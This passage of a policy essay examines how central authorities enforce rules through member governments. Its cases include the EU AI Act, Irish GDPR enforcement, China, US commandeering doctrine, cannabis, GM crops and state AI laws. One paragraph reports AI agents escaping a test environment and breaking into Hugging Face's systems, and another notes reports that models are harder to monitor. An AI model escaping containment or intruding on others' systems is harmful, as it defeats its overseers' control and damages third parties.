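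Naming an authority doesn't prove that a country can enforce the law either. Ireland was on the early list because it gave the work to existing regulators, including its central bank, its media regulator and its health and safety authority, as Euronews (2025) reported. A new national AI office was to coordinate them later. Being on the list didn't show that a health and safety inspector could test an AI system. Whittington and colleagues add that the Act gives governments a broad template but limited guidance on applying it with scarce resources. Germany also has to coordinate the work with its federal states (Länder), and the conference of digital ministers it set up for this purpose cannot make binding decisions.

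The delay already affects the enforcement of rules in force. A company in Croatia that passes off its chatbot as a human may be breaking EU law, but Croatia has not designated anyone to fine it under the Act.

The Commission has so far treated missed deadlines as a lack of capacity. When Italy and Hungary missed an earlier deadline in November 2024 for naming the bodies that protect fundamental rights, a spokesperson told Euronews that the Commission was in contact with both and supporting them. Two years later, Hungary had also missed the next deadline. In November 2026, Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to open formal proceedings against the late governments, which can lead to fines on those countries.

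### What the AI Office can do itself

The AI Office bypasses the national governments. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from companies that make general-purpose models, evaluate the models, request access to them, order corrections and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the unit that would evaluate the models had 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites slightly different numbers from a Commission official: 145 staff in the whole office, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget.

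Those staffing numbers would be far too low for supervising every user of AI in Europe, but they are less alarming for supervising the few companies that build the most capable models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for active enforcement, wanted the office to concentrate on those companies. If there were a dozen of them, the evaluation unit would have three people for each.

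The first test of these powers came in July 2026, before they took effect, when AI agents running on OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that it was unclear whether the Act covered the breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The central authority, which could punish some of the harm done by released models, might therefore have no power to punish harm done by a model before its release.

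By late November the Commission had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, followed by further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) that month summarised an open letter to EU leaders, which urged the Commission to go further, with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, had already complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted. Four months is a short time for an investigation of this kind, so the absence of a fine proves little yet.

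The letter also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what the companies declare about themselves. The AI Office therefore has its own principal-agent problem. The companies know far more about their models than any official does and have reasons to present those models favourably.

Direct enforcement also moves the political pressure to the central authority, which can lack the will to enforce just as a member can. Soares reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". The New York Times reported that the Commission's leaders had not decided in September whether to tighten AI regulation, given the economic and diplomatic harm it might do them if other countries did not follow.

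### Ireland and the data protection law

National enforcement of the AI Act is too recent to judge by its results. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs what organisations may do with personal data, has a longer record, as national regulators have enforced it since May 2018. For a company active in several countries, the regulator where it has its main EU establishment takes the lead. This *lead-authority rule* spares the company from answering to 27 regulators about the same conduct.

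Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland, with little more than 1 per cent of the EU's population, leads investigations into them on behalf of nearly all EU residents. It also depends on these companies for jobs and tax. If EU residents benefit equally from enforcing the law against Meta, about 99 per cent of the benefit goes to people outside Ireland, but only Ireland risks losing Meta's investment.

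Critics concluded that Ireland was deliberately slow. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2021 that 98 per cent of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. That year, the European Parliament called on the Commission to open proceedings against Ireland. The Irish Data Protection Commission rejected the criticism and published figures showing that it had concluded more than half of the cross-border complaints it led. The two counts are not directly comparable, because the campaigners looked for draft decisions and many complaints end without one. The regulator also had limited capacity, with a 2021 budget of about €19 million, roughly Meta's revenue for two hours.

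Other regulators have a way to overrule the lead. It must send them its draft decision, and they have four weeks to object. If it rejects their objections, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national regulators sit. The board normally decides by a two-thirds majority, and the lead must then issue a final decision that follows the board's. The board changed Ireland's drafts substantially in several large cases:

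| Case | Ireland's draft | Result after the board's decision |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp's privacy notices (2021) | A fine of €30 million to €50 million | A fine of €225 million |
| Advertising on Facebook and Instagram (January 2023) | Meta could rely on its contract with users to justify personalised advertising | Meta could not rely on it, and paid fines of €390 million in total |
| Facebook's transfers of data to the United States (May 2023) | An order to stop, with no fine | An order to stop and a fine of €1.2 billion |

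In the advertising case, Ireland's regulator and the board disagreed about what the law meant. The regulator thought that personalised advertising could be part of the service users had signed up for, and the board did not. The regulator's opinion could be read as reluctance to enforce the law. The transfers case is harder to explain that way, because Ireland itself had proposed ordering Meta to stop the transfers, and that order threatened Meta's European business more than a fine did.

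The board can correct a lenient draft, but in the ordinary procedure it has to wait for one. The advertising complaints were filed the day the GDPR took effect, and the final decisions came more than four and a half years later. An emergency procedure can avoid this wait. In July 2023 Norway, which applies the GDPR without being an EU member, temporarily banned Meta's behavioural advertising on its territory, then began fining the company a million kroner a day for ignoring the ban. In October the board told Ireland to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area.

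In the advertising case, the board had also ordered the Irish regulator to open a new and broader investigation into Meta. The regulator went to court with a more basic objection, that the board had no power to direct its investigations. In January 2025 the EU's General Court sided with the board. A central body could thus lawfully order a member's officials to start work as well as correct work they had finished. Hamilton had thought such an order would fail without an army behind it. The Irish regulator, which had opposed the new investigation, still largely controls its pace and thoroughness.

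In November 2025 the EU adopted a procedural regulation to speed up cross-border cases. From April 2027, the lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases, and it will have to share a summary of the main issues with the other regulators early on. This should reveal differences of interpretation before the lead authority has spent years on its own reading. The deadlines may help less, judging by the record of the AI Act. noyb, the Austrian group behind many of the complaints against Meta, argued that the new procedures were so complicated that they might slow cases down.

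EU lawmakers had meanwhile tried central supervision instead. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, the Commission itself supervises the largest online platforms, and under the AI Act it does the same for general-purpose models. A company can no longer affect who supervises it by choosing where to put its headquarters, but enforcement now depends on whether one office has enough staff and is willing to act.

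### Local governments in China

Enforcing central rules through local officials can be difficult even in a unitary state, so members' autonomy is not the whole problem. China's central leadership controls the appointment of provincial leaders and can remove them, and no court can protect a province against it. The leadership has used this power to impose sweeping bans, such as the 2021 ban on cryptocurrency mining.

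Even so, the central government needs local officials to carry out its policies, and lets them vary a good deal. Wu quotes the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann's account of a "point-to-surface" method, in which local officials develop their own models and central leaders choose which to spread. AI policy has followed this method in part. Shanghai and Shenzhen adopted their own regulations to promote the AI industry in 2022, before the national government issued its rules on chatbots and other generative AI. Under those national rules, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public generally files first with the internet regulator's provincial office, which reviews the application before the central office does.

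Local governments also want their own AI companies to prosper. Wu argues that technology companies have become regulators alongside the central and local authorities, because governments depend on them as suppliers and gatekeepers. The companies use local protectionism and the differences between jurisdictions to advance their interests. Wu sees a similar development in the United States and describes the two countries as partly converging. A Chinese city with a favoured company is therefore tempted in much the same way as Ireland, although it has no constitutional right to act on the temptation. It is hard to establish how often cities do so, because inspections that were never carried out leave little evidence.

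Local officials can also distort a policy by doing too much. When the central government encouraged experiments with "social credit", a loose set of schemes for recording whether people and firms keep the law and their promises, some cities began giving residents points for all sorts of behaviour. Rongcheng, in Shandong province, started each resident with 1,000 points. At the end of 2020 the central government told local authorities to stop inventing penalties without a legal basis, and it later published national lists of what they could record. It needed no lawsuit or vote to correct them, but it did so only after they had improvised for several years.

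Beijing's power over careers gives officials a strong reason to obey, especially where superiors can measure results. *Selective Policy Implementation in Rural China* (1999), by Kevin O'Brien and Lianjiang Li, found that rural officials enforced unpopular policies with clear targets that counted towards promotion, such as birth limits and tax collection, while neglecting popular policies that were harder to quantify, such as limits on the fees they could charge villagers.

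Strong incentives can also corrupt the measurements. For years local governments ran many of the monitors that their superiors used to judge their progress on air pollution. Michael Greenstone and colleagues, in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), compared the readings just before and just after each city automated its monitors. Reported concentrations of coarse particles jumped by 35 per cent and stayed higher, although satellite data showed no matching rise in pollution. The central government got reliable figures by having the monitors send their readings directly to it instead of through local officials.

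## When a member government openly refuses

Ireland's data protection regulator was slow, but it said throughout that it was applying EU law. Other governments announce that they will not carry out a central rule, or pass laws that contradict it. The central authority then faces a government that has publicly committed itself, often with its voters' support. The authority's chances of prevailing depend on how the member refuses and whether it wants a looser or stricter rule than the centre does.

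### Four ways to refuse

| What the member does | American example | Is it lawful there? | What the centre can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholds help | Cities whose police do not assist federal immigration agents | Generally yes | Send its own staff |
| Passes a contrary law | California's legalisation of medical cannabis in 1996 | The state may repeal its own ban but cannot lift the federal one | Enforce its own law, or ask a court to set the state's aside |
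| Declares the central rule void | South Carolina's rejection of federal tariffs in 1832 | No | Sue, and carry on enforcing |
| Blocks central officials or court orders | Arkansas's use of soldiers to keep Black students out of a school in 1957 | No | Use force if the member will not back down |

A single law can combine several forms of refusal. In 2021, Missouri declared a range of federal gun laws invalid within the state and made police departments liable for penalties of $50,000 if they helped enforce them. A federal appeals court struck down the act in 2024, holding that Missouri could withhold its help, but not by declaring federal law invalid. If Missouri had told its police to spend their time on other crimes, federal agents would have lost the same help and the state would have had a much stronger case.

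Arkansas is a rare case in which the centre used its army. A federal court had ordered a high school in Little Rock to admit nine Black students, and the governor stationed the state's National Guard outside to stop them. President Eisenhower sent in paratroopers, who escorted the students to class. The next year, the governor closed all the city's public high schools. Troops could stop the state from blocking students at the door, but they could not keep the schools open, because the state and the city still controlled the teachers and the budget.

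### The rule against commandeering

American states have a constitutional right to withhold help from the federal government. Since 1992, the Supreme Court has forbidden *commandeering*, in which Congress orders state governments to make or carry out federal policy. The first case, *New York v. United States*, concerned a law that required each state to arrange disposal for the low-level radioactive waste produced inside its borders or take ownership of it. The Court struck down the ownership penalty but upheld the law's financial rewards and a provision that let states with disposal sites turn away waste from states that had made no arrangements.

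*Printz v. United States* (1997) extended the rule from legislatures to individual officials. A federal law had required local police chiefs to check the backgrounds of handgun buyers until a national computer system was ready. Two sheriffs objected, and the Court ruled for them five to four. In dissent, Justice David Souter relied on *The Federalist 27*, in which Hamilton expected the federal government to use state magistrates. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, answered that the passage required state officers only to avoid obstructing federal law.

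In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Court applied the rule to prohibitions as well. Congress had barred states from authorising sports betting, and New Jersey wanted to allow it. The Court saw no real difference between ordering a legislature to pass a law and ordering it not to pass one. It held that a federal law can preempt a state law only if it regulates private persons, by giving them duties or rights. This makes part of Hamilton's advice a constitutional requirement, although the Court also denies the federal government the help from state officers that he was counting on.

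Congress therefore cannot preempt state AI laws merely by telling legislatures not to regulate AI. But the Court in *Murphy* accepted a 1978 law that forbids states to regulate airline fares, because its real effect is to give airlines a right to set fares free of state control. A ban on new state duties for AI developers could probably survive on the same reasoning, especially if the same law also gave developers federal duties.

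Most federations outside the United States let the centre use its members' officials. In his dissent in *Printz*, Justice Stephen Breyer pointed to Germany, Switzerland and the European Union, where the members carry out many central laws. He noted that Europeans defend this partly because it protects the members from a larger central bureaucracy. Under the American rule, states can easily refuse, so Congress must pay for enforcement itself or offer states money to do it.

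The law professors Jessica Bulman-Pozen and Heather Gerken argued in *Uncooperative Federalism* (2009) that members can also resist from the inside. A state that runs a federal programme knows its details and would be hard to replace, so state officials can bend the programme towards their own views. Before the 1996 welfare reform, for example, states obtained permission to depart from federal welfare rules, and their experiments helped to change national policy. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken think such dissent is valuable because the federal government cannot ignore it as easily as it can ignore a speech. They suggest that a ban on commandeering may reduce this dissent, since a state that can refuse to run a programme has less reason to take part and press for changes.

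Their argument suits policies that the centre can tolerate a state applying badly for a few years while the two argue. It would be a poor defence of a state that used its role in a pathogen-control programme to weaken the controls.

### A federal ban without state police

Cannabis in the United States shows how much force a central ban can lose when member governments merely stop using their police to enforce it. The federal Controlled Substances Act of 1970 banned the drug throughout the country, but California legalised medical use in 1996. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) that Congress could forbid even home-grown cannabis in a state that allowed it. Colorado and Washington still legalised recreational use in 2012.

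The federal government did not have the staff to use its victory. The law professor Robert Mikos estimated in *On the Limits of Supremacy* (2009) that federal authorities handled only about 1 per cent of cannabis cases. Federal agents could raid a large grower, but they could not replace the state and local police who had dealt with the other 99 per cent. Political will also faded, and from late 2014 Congress barred the Justice Department from spending money to prevent states from carrying out their medical cannabis laws.

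The federal cannabis ban still had some force where it depended on a few institutions that needed federal approval. Most banks avoided cannabis businesses, and companies could not lawfully ship the drug between legalising states. A central government needs local police to enforce a ban on millions of growers and buyers, but it would be much easier to manage without them if only a dozen companies could break the ban.

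### Cotton in Gujarat

When a laxer member refuses, as with cannabis, it opens a gap in the centre's control. India had a similar experience with a crop. Its Genetic Engineering Approval Committee, part of the central environment ministry, decides whether farmers may grow genetically modified plants. But agriculture is largely a state matter, and the central rules rely on state and district committees to inspect fields and act against violations.

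In 2001 the committee was still considering an application from Mahyco, the Indian partner of the American company Monsanto, to sell cotton with a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. The gene makes the plant produce a protein that kills bollworms, caterpillars that eat cotton bolls. That autumn, bollworms badly damaged ordinary cotton in Gujarat, a state in western India, but did little harm to a variety called Navbharat 151. Tests showed it contained the same gene. A local seed company had been selling it without approval, and farmers had planted roughly 10,000 acres.

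The central committee ordered the crop destroyed, but Gujarat's government refused. It would have had to send officials to burn the healthy fields of farmers whose neighbours had just lost their crops. Farmers' organisations defended the growers, and most of the cotton went to market. The state refused partly because much of the crop had already been picked by the time the order arrived. The central government had no inspectors of its own to send instead.

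In March 2002 the committee approved three of Mahyco's modified varieties. It had been reviewing them for years, so the episode in Gujarat cannot be the only reason, but thousands of acres of healthy cotton made further delay harder to defend. Navbharat 151 never received approval, but seed descended from it kept selling in Gujarat and spread to other states, at far lower prices than the approved varieties. This seed came without the separate packet of ordinary cotton seed that was supplied with the approved varieties to plant around the field. The ordinary cotton slows the spread of resistance, because bollworms that feed on it survive without becoming resistant and breed with the others.

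The approval made the original dispute less important, but the centre still could not control the next product. Farmers later began planting cotton that also tolerates the weedkiller glyphosate, which saves them the cost of weeding by hand. Mahyco withdrew its application for such a variety in 2016, so no legal version was on sale. Soon afterwards, a central inspection team estimated that the illegal cotton covered about 15 per cent of the cotton land in the main growing states. In June 2019, more than a thousand farmers gathered in Maharashtra to watch and support an open planting of it. Seed industry groups, which compete with the illegal sellers and have no exact count, estimated that sales of illegal packets rose from about 3 million in 2020 to 7.5 million in 2021.

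Modified cotton did not cause a disaster, and the farmers may have been right about its benefits. The case is still worrying because seed is easy to copy and carry across a state border, so growers in other states obtained it through a gap in one state's enforcement. The central committee would have been no better able to stop the unapproved seed if it had turned out to be harmful.

### Europe's bans on approved crops

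In Europe the positions were reversed. The EU had approved several genetically modified crops, including MON 810, a Monsanto maize that resists insects, and some member countries refused to let farmers grow them. EU law allowed a country to suspend an approved crop temporarily if new evidence suggested a risk. Austria, France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg used this rule to impose bans, although the EU's scientific advisers found no new evidence that justified them.

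The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel ruled against the bans because the six countries had not based them on a proper assessment of risk. It also ruled against the EU's long delay in approving new crops, but it did not decide whether modified crops were safe. The panel held the EU responsible for its members' bans even though the Commission had opposed them, and the ruling gave the Commission no new power over those members.

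The Commission tried several times to make countries lift their bans, but it needed support from the Council, where national governments vote. In 2005 and in later votes, large majorities sided with the countries that had bans. Many of these governments had no ban of their own, but they apparently did not want the Commission to force a crop on an unwilling member. French courts annulled France's ban on MON 810 in 2011 and 2013, and each time the French government imposed a new one.

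A 2015 EU directive finally made it lawful for member countries to refuse to grow genetically modified crops. A country can now ask the company behind a crop to leave its territory out of the approval, or ban cultivation itself for reasons such as land use, farm policy or the economic effects on its farmers. It cannot justify a ban with safety claims that contradict the EU's scientific assessment. By the deadline that October, 17 countries and four regions in two others had asked companies to exclude them. The companies agreed, and nearly all the EU's modified maize continued to grow in Spain, with some in Portugal.

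This worked because a ban on growing a crop affects only farms inside the country. An Austrian ban on growing modified maize does not stop a Spanish farmer from growing it or an Austrian company from importing modified animal feed. The Commission also proposed letting countries ban the use of approved modified food and feed, but the European Parliament rejected that plan in October 2015, partly because border controls on such goods would have broken up the single market. The union could tolerate stricter members as long as their rules applied to local farming and did not restrict trade.

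The EU thereby gave up a common policy on cultivation. This was tolerable because its own scientists thought the crops were safe, so a country that grew or banned them did not endanger its neighbours. Letting countries opt out in the other direction, by growing crops that the EU considered dangerous, would have reopened the kind of gap that India had in Gujarat.

### State AI laws and the president

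American states that regulate AI are also stricter than the federal government. They have defied the president's policy, which Congress twice declined to enact in 2025, but they have not disobeyed federal law, because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute. Federal law can displace state law, but "the absence of federal law cannot", as Rubenstein writes in *Federalism & Algorithms*.

The first attempt was the moratorium that the Senate rejected almost unanimously in July, after the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn forced a vote. It would have stopped states from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, objects that it would have applied even to state laws that didn't conflict with federal law, and that it offered no federal oversight in return.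 That November, the president asked Republicans to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill (Common Dreams, *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban*, 2025), but that attempt also failed.

He then turned to the agencies he controls. The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) instructed federal departments, not state legislatures. Besides the task force and the broadband penalty, it gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the "onerous" state laws and asked other departments to consider limiting grants to states that promise not to enforce such laws. It also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a reporting standard for AI models that would override state rules. Finally, it asked for draft legislation that would let states keep their laws on child safety, data centres and their own purchases of AI.

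In its proposals for that legislation, published in March 2026, the White House said that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*. States would keep general laws against fraud and harm to children, and would still control where data centres go.

States kept passing AI laws. New York's governor signed a safety law for the most capable AI models in December 2025, days after the order. Connecticut followed in May 2026 with a law covering AI in hiring, consumer services and platforms for young people. Illinois also adopted a safety law for advanced models. By then, members of both parties opposed the president's approach. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia, two of them Republicans, objected to the communications commission's plans, according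 to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

### The industry's case for one rulebook

Developers train a model once and offer it across the country, so they cannot easily build one version for Colorado and another for Texas. A state law on how companies build models therefore affects people who never voted for the legislators who wrote it. According to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), Elon Musk's company xAI made this argument against Colorado's 2024 act, which it said would cover any AI system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the system was built or used.

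Some rules are also hard to follow together. Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, cited online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. States may also define an AI product differently. According to Keith, Schruers warned that such differences hurt small companies most and could lead some services to withdraw from a state. Suppose that following each state's rules cost $20,000 a year. Complying in all fifty states would cost $1 million, which Google would hardly notice but which could pay several engineers at a start-up.

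CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion in total through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. An estimate of federal revenue also leaves out any harm the state laws would have prevented.

The industry's case has some support in constitutional history. Arizona once limited trains to 14 passenger cars or 70 freight cars, citing safety. The Supreme Court struck down the limit in 1945 because train length, if regulated at all, needed a single national rule. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, uses this and other cases to outline a possible "obstruction doctrine" that would bar states from obstructing national markets, responses or projects. Its author says a handful of cases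 does not justify rewriting the law.

The industry has another reason to want federal action soon. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, which favours light regulation of technology, said in May that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because differing state laws keep accumulating. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) also quotes a concern that a patchwork of laws would hurt American companies competing with foreign ones.

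### The states' case

A single national rulebook is useful only if someone writes it. The 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules for a decade without replacing them with federal ones, and the consumer group Public Citizen criticised the plan for the defence bill on the same grounds. Rubenstein adds that Americans disagree about whether AI policy should aim for safety, civil rights, growth or something else. National policy already changed aims when President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked President Biden's main AI order. State laws keep some protections in place when the presidency changes hands.

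States have also supplied much of the material for a proposed federal law. A bipartisan draft released by two members of Congress in June 2026 appears to borrow from safety laws for advanced models in California, New York and Illinois, according to analysts cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). This borrowing is better evidence for the value of local experiment than the usual appeal to "laboratories of democracy", but it shows only that lawmakers copied the ideas. Most of the state laws are too new for anyone to know whether they make AI safer.

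The Constitution gives states considerable protection too. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from closely confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. The Court rejected the idea that a state law is invalid just because it changes how companies behave in other states. That weakens xAI's complaint about Colorado's reach, but a court could still decide that a particular AI law burdens interstate trade too much.

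A state's law normally does little about a dangerous laboratory in another state. But several leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, so a strict California law applies to them at home. Other states can add conditions on what those companies sell to their residents. More regulation also has public support. In a survey Hendrix cites, 65 per cent of Americans, including 53 per cent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

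Each case is strongest on a different kind of law. If two states ask for safety reports of different lengths, a company can write the longer one and satisfy both. The industry's complaint is much more serious when obeying one state's law means breaking another's, as in Schruers's example. Alan Butler, the head of EPIC, told the same panel that ordinary preemption could settle direct conflicts once Congress had passed a strong law. That would settle conflicts between state and federal law, but two states' laws could still conflict on matters the federal law did not cover.

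### What pressure achieved without a court ruling

The administration's clearest apparent success was in Colorado. The state's 2024 act would have required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users to assess their systems every year. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, mainly on free-speech and trade grounds, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The department objected that the act made companies guard against unintended discrimination but exempted efforts to increase diversity, as CNA's *US Justice Department intervenes in xAI challenge to Colorado tech law* reported. On 14 May, the governor signed a law replacing the act.

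The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments. Companies must instead tell people when an automated system plays a real part in a decision about matters such as jobs or loans. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision can ask for an explanation, correct false data and request a human review where commercially reasonable. Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026) says the rewrite also left out the diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged.

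But Colorado had been moving in this direction before the president's order. Governor Jared Polis called the 2024 act complex when he signed it and soon set up a group to revise it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* reports that he had also backed the federal moratorium, which the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, opposed. The legislature had already postponed the act from February to June 2026, so it had a reason to finish the rewrite soon even if no one sued. The lawsuit probably influenced the timing and some details more than the decision to rewrite the act.

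It did lead directly to a pause in enforcement, which Weiser and xAI requested together. The US District Court for the District of Colorado granted the pause in its *Minute Order* (2026) of 27 April, without ruling on whether the act was constitutional. The order also covers any replacement law. It gives xAI 28 days after the state finishes writing its detailed rules to ask for an injunction, and it bars Weiser from pursuing violations committed up to 14 days after the court decides on that request. The new law requires him to write some of those rules by 1 January 2027, the day it takes effect. If he finishes on that day, xAI can wait until 29 January to file, and the law will take effect before the state can enforce it.

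The Federal Trade Commission had less effect. The president ordered it to explain by March when a state law that makes a company alter truthful AI outputs would conflict with the federal ban on deceiving consumers. It didn't release a draft until July, and by then Colorado had repealed the act that the draft singled out (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Even a final statement would only be the agency's reading of an old statute, and a court could disagree.

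A court can suspend a state's law, which pressure alone cannot do, and this happened in Minnesota. In May 2026 the state banned AI tools that create fake nude images of real people, with only one vote against the bill in either chamber. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that xAI sued three days before the ban took effect on 1 August, arguing that it restricted free speech, and that the Justice Department supported the company. A district judge refused to halt the law, partly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. On 2 October an appeals court suspended it while the case continues. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*, so it provides little basis for predicting how other AI laws would fare.

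Pressure worked best on a state whose governor already wanted to change course. The governors of New York and Connecticut supported their states' laws and signed them despite the threat of lawsuits and the risk to broadband money.

### From a ceiling to a floor

The draft of June 2026 offered the two sides a trade. The largest developers would have had to publish safety plans and let licensed auditors inspect them every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In return, for three years states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build models, but not how people use them. The EU had divided power over crops in roughly the same way, with members controlling local use and the union controlling the common market. Two software industry groups supported the draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, objected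 to the limits on states.

Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, later split the draft into several bills, and its rules for advanced models went into the FRONTIER Act. In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Her version would also require companies to disclose when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

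A federal floor would close gaps in states with weak rules, but it would give the industry much less of the uniformity it wants. Courts would also have to decide which laws are stricter. Suppose the federal law required companies to report dangerous flaws confidentially, and a state required them to publish the same flaws. Publication would tell the public more but might also help attackers, so it is not obvious which law protects people better.

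The midterm elections of November 2026 made a federal ceiling less likely but did not make a floor easy to pass. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber, or 290 and 67 if everyone votes, so a floor that President Trump opposed would need many Republican votes. At the panel in December, Butler did not expect a comprehensive law within a year, and the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia was not confident of one either.

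The states face no such deadlock. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Some Republicans are also pursuing legislation. Fiefia withdrew his AI safety bill earlier in the year but plans to reintroduce it in the coming session.

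## What partial enforcement achieves

While Congress is deadlocked, Connecticut and New York have AI laws that many other states lack. Most controls on technology likewise cover only some places or companies, and those not covered can take over the business that the rules stopped.

### Counting what moves

*Leakage* is the share of the suppressed activity that reappears where the rule does not apply. Suppose a region makes 100 units of a dangerous chemical a year and a ban stops 80 of them. If leakage is 25 per cent, factories elsewhere make 20 extra units, so the ban cuts world production by 60 units. The 20 units that the region still makes are not leakage, because their production never stopped. More inspectors at home could stop that production, but some of it might then move abroad too.

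This sum is correct only if every unit is equally harmful. If the factories elsewhere are careless, a relocated unit may do more harm than the one it replaced. At 25 per cent leakage, the ban increases total harm if each relocated unit is more than four times as harmful as the one it replaced, because 20 such units do more damage than the original 80. At 50 per cent leakage, the ban increases total harm if each relocated unit is more than twice as harmful.

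Leakage also matters for weakest-link risks. Take again the 50 members that each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year. Suppose 45 adopt a rule that cuts each one's risk to 0.1 per cent, and five refuse.

| Yearly risk of each of the 45 | Yearly risk of each of the five | Chance of at least one disaster in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no rule) | 1% | about 40% |
| 0.1% | 1% (nothing moves) | about 9% |
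| 0.1% | 5% (activity moves to them) | about 26% |
| 0.1% | 9% (more moves, or they handle it badly) | about 40% |

The rule removes more than three quarters of the total risk even if five members, a tenth of the membership, ignore it, provided no activity moves to them. If activity does move to them and raises their risk to 5 per cent each, the rule still removes about a third. It stops reducing the total risk only when theirs reaches about 9 per cent each.

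But the five then account for most of the danger. If the 45 obedient members eliminated their remaining risk, the total risk would fall only from 26 to 23 per cent. Governments often tighten the rules on those who already obey, because they are the easiest to reach, but in this example doing so achieves very little.

### Ten factories and two prosecutions

Enforcement can also be patchy because the authority has too few staff. Deterrence depends on the size of the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. If a factory saves $10,000 a year by breaking a rule and the fine is $30,000, an owner who thinks only about money will obey when the yearly chance of a fine is above one in three.

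Mark Kleiman, an American scholar of crime policy, studied how a small staff can reach that level. A prosecutor's office might oversee ten such factories and know of every breach, but have time for only two cases a year. If all ten break the rule and the office picks cases at random, each factory has a 20 per cent chance of being fined, so its expected fine is $6,000. Cheating is still profitable at that level of risk, so the office deters nobody even when it works at full capacity.

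Now suppose the office numbers the factories and announces that it will always prosecute the lowest-numbered offenders first. Factories 1 and 2 would be certain to pay if they offended, so they obey. The office can then use both prosecutions on factories 3 and 4, which obey for the same reason, and so on down the list. All ten obey, and the office prosecutes nobody. Kleiman called this approach "dynamic concentration". He explained in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, a 2009 post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that the authority concentrates on some offenders until they comply and then uses the freed capacity on others.

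A temporary increase in staff can have the same result. If the office can handle four cases for one year, the expected fine rises to $12,000 and all ten factories obey. The extra staff can then leave, because the office can still handle two cases and would be sure to prosecute any factory that started cheating alone. *The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) calls this "tipping" from a high-violation equilibrium to a low-violation one, and it works only if the potential offenders are deterrable enough.

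The example makes the prosecutors' job easier by assuming they can find a breach without any effort. If they had to visit factories to find breaches, they would have to keep visiting the ones that already obeyed, and could not move on to the next factory on the list so easily.

The evidence from real offenders is mixed. In Hawaii, judges began giving people on probation a short jail stay immediately after every failed drug test, instead of a long sentence after many failures. Angela Hawken and Kleiman reported in 2009 that 21 per cent of these probationers were arrested within a year, against 47 per cent of a comparison group. When Pamela Lattimore and colleagues (2016) tested the approach in four other states, they found no overall reduction in arrests.

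Kleiman's *When Brute Force Fails*, a research report for the US Justice Department, recommends concentrating enforcement on particular offences, offenders, and times and places. Concentrating on a place is the riskiest of these for a technology that can move, since offenders can go elsewhere. An authority that concentrates on particular companies can follow them, at least within its own borders.

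### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

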